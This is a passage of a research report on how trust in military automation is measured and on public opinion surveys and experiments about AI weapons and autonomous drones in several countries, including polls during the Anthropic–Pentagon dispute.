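Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used the measure in the middle row, which counts all 20 errors as overreliance. Another 10 looked at whether people changed their answers, as in the bottom row. That measure gives better evidence that the machine misled someone, but it leaves out cases where wrong advice made a person more confident in a mistake they might otherwise have caught.

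Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, write that there is still no definitive, objective way to measure calibration. They propose to measure what poor calibration costs:

calibration distance = total of the best possible rewards − total of the rewards obtained

If 100 decisions are worth one point each and a team earns 83 points, its distance from a perfect score is 17. This distance can be compared across different tasks, but it doesn't show whether the team lost those points by trusting the machine too much or too little. It can also count errors that had a cause other than trust, such as a photograph so poor that both the person and the machine misread it.

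### Signals from the body

Researchers can collect physiological measures continuously, without stopping an operator to fill in a form. Gaze is the easiest of these to interpret, since looking away from a display is also a behaviour. People seem to look less at automation when they think it performs well, but Patton points out that researchers who use gaze this way have to assume that people attend to whatever they are looking at.

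Heart rate is a weaker measure of trust, because a pilot's heart may race either when the autopilot seems unreliable or when the landing is difficult. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but did not use them to measure trust, because they judged that the suitable physiological measures all reflected arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. Brain recordings don't solve this problem, because researchers still need a questionnaire or a behaviour to decide which brain signals count as trust. Any faults in the questionnaire or behavioural measure then affect the brain measure too.

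### How well trust scores predict reliance

People who say they trust a machine more do not use it much more than others do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and use, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". It also found that, in experiments that varied a machine's reliability, trust ratings increased twice as fast as use when reliability rose. An army that surveys its soldiers' trust after a software upgrade could therefore overestimate how much their use of the system will change.

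This need not conflict with the pasteurisation experiments, where operators used the automation when they trusted it, because a correlation across people is different from a change within one person. Suppose one gunner rates a system 5 out of 7 and uses it 40% of the time, while another rates it 3 and uses it 60% of the time. After an upgrade, both ratings go up by one point and both gunners use the system 10 percentage points more, but the more trusting gunner still uses it less than the other.

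This is partly because use also depends on self-confidence, as John Lee found with the simulated plant. Patton saw the same pattern in newer experiments, including one in which participants looked for hostile ships. How hard participants found the work also affected use.

Ranes and colleagues found a similar gap among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator and could hand any of them over to automation. They filled in Jian's scale after each of four five-minute trials. Neither these scores nor an earlier questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology predicted how long they left the automation on. They automated tracking and resource management more often than the other two tasks, and accepted more of the system's prompts to use automation when their workload was high.

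The participants were experienced military pilots, which is rare in this research, but there were only 17 of them. With a group that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The pilots also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, so their behaviour did not closely follow its trustworthiness either.

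Porter and Fealing tested TOAST on a larger group of 294 people recruited online. The participants had to send live cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse, and could leave the sorting to an automated system called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. At first, people could accept or override each of its choices. They then had to decide whether to hand over four objects at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error.

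After the first stage, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the worse version of Helper but not among those with the better one, so the scores did reflect performance. Yet the final scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the researchers' measure of reliance, which was how steeply people moved toward manual sorting as the penalties rose. On that measure, someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both show no change. The experiment therefore shows that TOAST scores did not predict how people responded to higher stakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they predicted how much people used Helper overall.

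Some studies do find a moderate link between trust scores and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed an AI's advice more often (correlation 0.425), and the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. The questions covered people's beliefs and intentions, and the researchers interpreted them as a measure of "subjective reliance". Questions so close to the behaviour may predict it better than general questions about trust.

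After a machine makes mistakes, people's trust in it can also fall more than their reliance on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust does not reliably bring an equal drop in reliance. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. It found that reliance fell less than trust. If soldiers behave the same way, they might keep following a faulty system even after they report trusting it less.

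### The Army's questionnaire for soldiers

The US Army has tried to develop a trust questionnaire suited to armed robots and the soldiers who would fight beside them. The work is part of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon set up in 2023. A laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events (Mezzacappa et al.).

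| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top game | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with the robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in use over two days and heard why some had failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought in a simulation with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems in mock battles over three weeks |
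| Engineering event | 23 | Tried a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or practised with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers used what went wrong in the early events to make the virtual environment more realistic. In the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon answered questions about trust before and after they trained with an armed drone, and again after platoon and company missions.

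The live-fire event, which was the closest to combat, ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it managed to align its weapon and finish a round of practice. A soldier who left with little trust in the drones or the robot might have judged their reliability accurately.

The laboratory wrote the questionnaire with advice from experts at the West Point military academy, including a major and a sergeant first class. The questionnaire centered on comparing the AI to a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier one relies on in combat. The questions covered life-or-death actions, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, protecting a flank, not shooting one's own side, and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. Soldiers answered on five-point scales, marked statements true or false, and explained their choices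 briefly in writing.

Comparing a robot with a human soldier is useful in practice because a commander may have to choose which to send. But the score depends on what respondents think of their human teammates as well as the robot. A soldier in a badly trained squad might prefer a robot he has a low opinion of, while one with an excellent partner might reject a good robot. Their scores could therefore differ even if they trusted the robot equally.

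The researchers next ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Using data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event, they extracted four factors. One covered whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions expressed trust but related to the factor negatively.

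Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once, and they planned to revise the scale. The small sample may be another reason. The three events involved 67 soldiers. The George Mason database uses a standard of at least ten people for each question in a new scale, so 67 soldiers are enough to test six questions. Some soldiers answered more than once, but repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from new people.

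The paper shows that realistic questions and experienced respondents were not enough to produce a working scale. This failure does not mean that soldiers' trust is impossible to measure. The paper gives no trust scores from the events, so it can't show whether soldiers trusted the robots.

### Three results called trust

To find out whether people trust software that identifies hostile aircraft, a pollster might ask whether the military should trust AI with this task. The answers would reflect people's general views of AI and of what militaries should be allowed to do, and respondents would face no consequences for a wrong answer.

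A conjoint experiment can show which features of the software people prefer. If ratings rise by 10 points when a person must approve each attack, respondents prefer that requirement, but they may still dislike every version they rated.

A switching rate measures how often people adopt the software's answer after it disagrees with theirs. It depends on their opinion of the software, their confidence in their own answers and how hard the images are. One person could oppose the software in the poll, rate it higher when a human approves each attack, and still switch to its answer in half of all disagreements. Only the switching data could show whether this person relied on the software when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong, and only if the researchers reported the two cases separately.

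## What opinion surveys find

Most Americans were wary of AI by late 2026, even in polls that did not mention weapons. In a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to think AI was moving too fast, but the two parties rated human control similarly important.

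On September 30, Quinnipiac University reported that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The share expecting more harm had risen over the previous year to 55% in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A yearly Gallup survey (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

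These totals depend on the answers that pollsters offer. In July 2026, YouGov asked a question much like the one on speed, and 63% of 1,559 adult citizens said AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac instead offered four courses of action for American AI companies. Of its respondents, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose slowing down, a total of 77%. Some people who think the current pace is about right may still choose caution when a pollster offers it. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 18, 2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

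Some of this distrust is directed at the people behind AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) instead asked respondents to rate the leaders' trustworthiness. A person might rate an executive as fairly trustworthy but still not trust them with a powerful technology, so answers to the two questions need not match.

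Americans also disagree about who should make decisions about AI. In ITIF's February poll, 22% put most trust in an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% in the military and 14% in AI companies, while 25% were unsure. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41%. Someone who opposes military AI may therefore doubt the software, the company that made it or the commanders who would use it, and a single question about trust can't separate these doubts.

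Trust also depends on the task. In YouGov's July poll, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 60% distrusted AI somewhat or fully. The polls differ in more than their wording, but an attack is an ethical decision as well as a technical one, so questions about AI in general may understate distrust of AI weapons.

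Attitudes also differ between countries. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people rated their agreement with statements about AI's benefits and risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The benefits included economic growth and better crisis planning, and the risks included unemployment and a loss of control over people's lives. Average agreement with the benefits was lowest in Finland (4.11), followed by Germany and France (both 4.25), and highest in Taiwan (5.00) and China (5.24). The American average was 4.55.

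China was the only country where people agreed more with the benefits than with the risks. Average agreement with the risks was 4.56 in China, 5.30 in the United States and 5.43 in France. People in an authoritarian state may be less willing to tell a pollster that they doubt a technology their government promotes, which could explain some of the difference.

### Six military uses in nine countries

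Jungherr and colleagues used the same survey to ask about military AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users aged 18 or over in each country between January 28 and March 2, 2026. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before the survey began, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much of the decision they left to the machine.

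| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision support** | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| **Human in the loop** | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| **Autonomous** | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

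The row labels are the researchers' own. The systems in the middle row only make recommendations, so in this report's terms they are also decision-support systems.

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and gave the autonomous lethal system the lowest rating of all. These are the averages for four of the six uses:

| Country | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous lethal system | People who rated the autonomous system |
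|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 902 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 903 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 796 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 747 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 674 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 779 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 846 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 754 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 767 |

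Jungherr and colleagues are inconsistent about where acceptance begins. They give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. They also say that the British average of 3.89 for the autonomous system falls below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4. Of the 54 averages (six uses in nine countries), 53 are on the favourable side of 4. The researchers call this qualified acceptance, and the averages support that description for most uses.

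It fits the autonomous system less well, because an average slightly above 4 can hide deep disagreement. American ratings of that system averaged 4.31, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) of 1.97. If equal numbers had chosen each of the seven answers, the standard deviation would have been 2. Many Americans must therefore have given the system a low rating.

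The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and the share who did ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. About 12% of the whole sample rated none of the six uses. These people were more likely to be women, older or less educated. They also tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy on principle and to see fewer benefits in AI.

Leaving out people who did not answer probably makes the published averages too favourable. In Germany, 246 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous system. If their ratings had averaged 3.5, the national average would have fallen from 4.15 to just under 4. The researchers' statistical models include estimates of missing answers based on each person's other answers, but the averages in the table do not.

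People in Taiwan rated an autonomous lethal system (5.06) about as highly as people in Britain rated the analysis of satellite images (5.08). This close match may mean little, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently, and the researchers' tests support only approximate comparisons of national averages. Differences within countries were also far larger than differences between them, which accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support. The sample excludes Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war with such systems.

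The description of the autonomous system may have raised its ratings. Respondents read about an AI-controlled *defence* system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", with no mention of civilians, mistakes or a machine hunting for targets in enemy territory. People might accept a system that stops an attack on their own soldiers but reject a drone that searches a town for people to kill. Jungherr and colleagues recognise this limit and expect an offensive version to be more closely tied to moral objections.

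The wording also makes it harder to tell how much autonomy itself matters. Only the lethal system was described with the words "without human intervention". The jamming drones were described as controlled by AI, without specifying whether a person supervised them. The unusually low ratings for the lethal system could therefore partly reflect that phrase. A fairer comparison would use the same phrase for the drones.

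A government can use polls to learn which uses its citizens are likely to accept. But these ratings don't measure how people would behave with a real system, so a commander can't use them to predict whether a crew will over-rely on a machine.

### What supporters have in common

People's views of military AI might depend on their views of AI in general, of machines killing people, or of military power. Jungherr and colleagues measured attitudes related to all three and used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how support varies with each attitude when the others stay the same.

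Belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for military AI. With other attitudes held constant, average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on the benefits scale. Hawkishness, or willingness to accept the use of military force, came second at 0.17 points.

Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, with a coefficient of −0.01 that could not be distinguished from zero. But in an analysis of the autonomous lethal system alone, people with stronger objections supported it less.

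The next table compares the two models. Each figure is the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, when an attitude is one standard deviation stronger.

| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI is beneficial | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI is risky | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.13 | +0.05 |
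| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

An objection to machines killing people would understandably do little to change someone's view of evacuation software. People with stronger objections were very slightly more supportive of the three non-lethal uses (+0.04), so campaigners against "killer robots" can't assume that people who share their principle will oppose military AI more widely. Even for the autonomous system, the effect was modest (−0.17). The researchers ran that analysis after their planned ones, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

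Two results went against the researchers' expectations. People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more, and so did people with more confidence in international rules and institutions. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who fear AI may also fear facing an enemy who has it. Others may see AI as both promising and dangerous because they think it is important.

Both surprises may also arise partly because some people tend to give high ratings to almost any statement, which would create positive links between scales that have little to do with one another. This habit could also inflate the link with AI's benefits and hide part of a negative link with principled opposition. The survey company removed people who gave identical answers throughout a set of questions under certain conditions, but that would not catch milder forms of the habit. The paper does not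 test this explanation.

The survey can't establish what causes support either. Believing that AI is beneficial may make people more willing to accept its military use, but admiring their country's drones might also improve their opinion of AI in general, or an interest in technology might lead to both views. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with everyday AI could matter more to public opinion than fear of killer robots, but they measured beliefs about AI and did not follow people as their experience of it changed. Survey experiments can get closer to causes.

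In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were slightly more supportive. Each one-point difference in trust was associated with a difference of about 0.04 to 0.06 points in support.

### How wording changes the result

Americans can seem to oppose or accept autonomous weapons, depending on the question. In the nine-country survey, they agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with an average of 6.05 out of 7. But they gave the autonomous defence system, which would make such decisions, an average rating of 4.31. More people answered the moral question than rated the system, so the averages do not cover exactly the same people. Even so, many respondents seem to have accepted the rule in the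 abstract and then made an exception when they read about a useful machine.

American polls show similar swings. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe a Gallup survey about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the questions about lethal force that the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults in March 2026 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Morning Consult also ran the ITIF poll in February, so a change of pollster does not explain differences between the February and March results.

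| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | The US developing autonomous weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Spring 2025 | The same, if other countries develop them first | 53% support, 32% oppose |
| February 2026 | Three policies on AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research but do not deploy, 13% no research |
| February 2026 | Researching and developing them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even without deploying them | 71% agree |
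| March 2026 | AI weapons ever deciding on their own to kill | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| March 2026 | Requiring a human operator to approve lethal force | 73% support, 13% oppose |

Mentioning other countries' weapons turned a nine-point lead for opponents in the Gallup survey into a 21-point lead for supporters. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of the opponents dropped their opposition. They may have thought that their country would need the weapons to defend itself, or that abstaining was pointless once others had them. The difference matters for policy, because people with the first reason might still support a treaty that prevented every country from having the weapons.

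The enemy in Gallup's question was hypothetical, but respondents probably found the threat plausible. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. A question that leaves out other countries is not neutral either, because it lets respondents imagine that their own government can decide whether these weapons exist. Both versions measure real opinions, and a government that quoted only one would mislead people about what the public thinks.

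ITIF's February results contain another apparent reversal, from 21% who wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons to 71% who wanted to research and develop them. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The second statement allowed for not deploying the weapons, so the 49% who supported research without deployment could accept it too. Together with the 21%, they make up 70%, close to the later total. It would be correct to report that 71% of Americans support developing AI weapons, but that figure is a poor measure of how many want to use them.

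The March poll shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. 75% of respondents agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and 73% supported requiring an operator's approval. Only 57% rejected ever allowing AI weapons to decide alone to take a life. If everyone who supported requiring approval had answered consistently, at least 73% would have rejected it.

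The question about AI weapons began "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, but the answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also ran in the opposite direction to the other questions, so people who favoured human control had to disagree. Respondents who were reading quickly or who tend to agree with statements could easily have given an answer they did not intend. About 16% of the sample must have agreed that AI weapons could decide alone, yet not opposed a rule that would prevent this. Some may have been unsure about the rule, but others probably misread a question.

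The lower figure may also reflect real disagreement. "Ever" covers extreme cases, such as a missile that will hit a ship before anyone can respond, and some people may want human approval as a rule but allow an exception there. The poll can't distinguish those people from the ones who misread the question. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), the sponsor's announcement of the poll, reports the more favourable 75% and leaves out the 57%.

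ITIF's poll question about concern found widespread worry about AI but hardly distinguished one worry from another. In the poll, 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the six AI uses on the list, including misinformation and online tracking. The poll's policy questions are more informative because people had to choose. Among Republicans, 35% favored deployment, compared with 16% of Democrats, although 81% of both parties wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force.

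Overall, the polls give good evidence that Americans want a person to control lethal force. Large majorities chose human control in differently worded questions, and a majority opposed letting machines decide alone even on the faulty question. The evidence that Americans oppose building autonomous weapons is weaker. Less than a majority were opposed in Gallup's survey, and opposition fell when the question mentioned other countries.

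### Opinion during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both 2026 polls on weapons coincided with a public argument about military AI. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nolan reported on February 27 that the company had rejected the Pentagon's "best and final" offer (*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, 2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

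The two sides did not openly disagree about autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", but also that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate its terms. Someone who sided with the Pentagon might therefore have opposed autonomous weapons but believed that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should set the rules.

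Polls during the dispute mostly found support for limits, but the level of support depended on the answers offered. In ITIF's poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused such uses. Of those polled, 41% chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 16% chose banning the company from doing business in the United States, 12% chose forcing it to allow the uses, and 31% were unsure. The poll did not offer the option of leaving the decision to the company, which 53% had supported in ITIF's poll less than two weeks earlier.

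In Change Research's survey of 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Naming Hegseth, a cabinet member, probably led some voters to answer based on whether they supported the government. Answers also differed by party in ITIF's survey, where 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans who knew about the dispute called penalising Anthropic government overreach.

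Support for Anthropic is also a poor measure of opposition to autonomous weapons, because the company's conditions covered surveillance as well. In the March poll, 66% wanted the military to adopt safeguards against both uses, but the poll combined them in one question. Someone who was worried only about surveillance would have had good reason to say yes.

In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot", so many answers may have depended heavily on the few sentences about it in the questionnaire. None of these polls asked the same people the same questions before and after the dispute, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's opinion of military AI.

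## Experiments on why people object

Opponents of autonomous weapons give moral reasons more often than technical ones. In a multinational Ipsos survey in 2020, about 61% of respondents opposed the weapons. Of these, 66% said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite these answers in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, but in their own experiment the risk of mistakes changed people's choices far more than accountability or dignity did.

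Some people doubt the machine's competence and fear, for example, that it will mistake farmers for fighters. Others object to letting a machine kill at all, however well it performs. Both groups may give the same answer in a poll, so researchers have to vary one feature at a time to tell the two objections apart.

### Whether a person or a machine decides

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested objections to machines in driving, parole, medicine and war, using Americans and Canadians recruited online. In the first military study, 242 people read about a US drone that spots a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Half read that an officer, Colonel Jones, decided to fire, and half that a computer system, CompNet, did. In both versions, the missile missed the suspect and killed four children on their way to school.

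Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for Jones or CompNet to make such decisions. Jones averaged 2.97 and CompNet 1.69, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The story had described Jones as compassionate and CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When the researchers repeated the study without those descriptions, which might have caused the gap, the averages were still 2.77 and 1.65.

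The aversion also persisted when the strike succeeded. In a study of 485 people, half read that the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. Their ratings were on average 0.71 points higher than those of the half who read about the failed strike. The gap between Jones and CompNet, averaged over both outcomes, was 1.63 points, so who decided affected ratings more than how the strike turned out. But one success doesn't prove that a machine is reliable, and participants could have approved of the outcome while still expecting CompNet to do worse than Jones next time.

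Bigman and Gray tested performance more directly with a medical case about whether a child should have risky surgery. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer; 72% did when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

The result changed when each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer. A 95% success rate did not make either significantly more acceptable, even though participants were told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. People may need to compare two options directly before a difference in performance affects their judgement. This could help explain opposition in polls, which usually ask about an autonomous weapon without describing the alternative.

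Bigman and Gray think it matters who decides because people want moral decisions to come from a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated CompNet's capacity to feel at only 1.16 out of 5, and in the first military study, ratings of the two deciders' minds statistically accounted for the gap in acceptability between them. But the researchers measured these perceptions rather than randomly varying them, so participants who already objected to CompNet might have rated its mind lower for that reason.

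Bigman and Gray tried to change how people saw the medical computer's mind by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions. People attributed more feeling to it than to a flat-voiced version (1.95 compared with 1.14), but did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. The researchers suggest that an emotional machine may also seem unnerving, which could cancel out any benefit. Their evidence that people object to machines making moral decisions is therefore much stronger than their evidence about why.

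In another medical study, 64 of 100 participants wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide. The researchers considered the study relatively inconclusive, but it suggests that decision-support systems may meet less resistance than autonomous weapons.

### The risk to civilians

Rosendorf and colleagues gave 999 Americans a similar choice in June 2022. Each respondent read one of several versions of a story about a United Nations force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either a drone flown by a human pilot or an autonomous drone. Respondents then chose between the two.

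| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The paper gives the first percentage, and the others follow from its odds ratios. The jump from 13% to 61% is very large for a survey experiment. Many people who would normally choose the human pilot seem willing to switch to the machine if it is even modestly safer for civilians.

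Among those who read that the risks were equal (second row), about 87% chose the human pilot. If people objected only to errors, about half of this group might have chosen the autonomous drone. Some may not have believed that the risks were equal, but in a separate survey of 300 people, even those who themselves estimated roughly equal risks tended to prefer the piloted drone. Most Americans thus seem to prefer a human decision-maker, but many would not accept more civilian deaths to have one.

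About a third still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. Some of them may have doubted the figures or thought the machine would fail in other ways, so we can't assume they all objected on principle.

People also tend to assume that an autonomous weapon will make more mistakes. The 300 respondents in the separate survey, who received no information about risk, on average put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. A military could therefore gain a lot of public support by showing that its autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than a piloted one, provided that this was true and people believed it.

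Respondents who answered "neither" still had to pick a drone, so choosing the autonomous one didn't necessarily mean supporting its use. The experiment shows how far good news about a machine can raise support, but it included no version in which the autonomous drone was the more dangerous of the two, so it doesn't show how far bad news would lower support.

The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which weakens the objection that Americans accepted the machine only because its targets were terrorists. Chinese respondents were more supportive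 overall, as in the nine-country survey.

### Errors people have seen

Watching a machine make a mistake may affect people differently from reading its error rate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

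Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the model's errors before they chose, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had seen none. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. An officer who trusts their own judgement might therefore reject advice that a civilian would accept.

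A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to treat each case individually. Targeting decisions probably meet neither condition. The American respondents expected the autonomous drone to make more mistakes, and people may want someone to consider each target as an individual before deciding to kill. This is an extrapolation, since most of this research concerns forecasts, medical advice and other civilian tasks.

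If the theory of seen errors is right, an autonomous weapon could kill fewer civilians than human pilots do and still lose public support after one widely reported mistake. Rosendorf's respondents read about error rates but did not see an error happen, so the experiment may overstate how much support such a weapon would keep after people saw it fail.

### Blame, explanation and dignity

If a machine picks the wrong target, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Its operator did not choose the target, its programmers could not foresee the attack, and a machine can't meaningfully be punished. Some philosophers think this "responsibility gap" makes autonomous weapons impermissible. Others reply that commanders and programmers can still be held responsible for recklessly building or launching one.

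To test whether this worry affects support, Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. This group was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than the group that read only about equal risks. Each group had about 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a larger sample gave the same result.

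When asked, 57% of the 1,037 Americans in one survey thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone. Yet those who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone than the other respondents. In the group that received no information about risk or accountability, only 8 of 216 people mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

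The null result shows only that this particular promise did not help. Accountability could still explain the objections, because one sentence about officers may not have reassured anyone. Respondents might have doubted that a military would punish its own commanders, or assumed from the start that someone would be held responsible for both drones.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. As the drone took over more of the decision, people blamed its operator less for civilian deaths. Interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, also fell, but trust in reliability hardly changed.

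That last finding seems to conflict with the much higher error rate that the 300 respondents expected from the autonomous drone. Asking them to estimate the risks of both drones invited them to compare a computer with a pilot, which may explain the difference. Zwald's result is therefore a reason for caution about saying that the public thinks autonomous weapons are unreliable.

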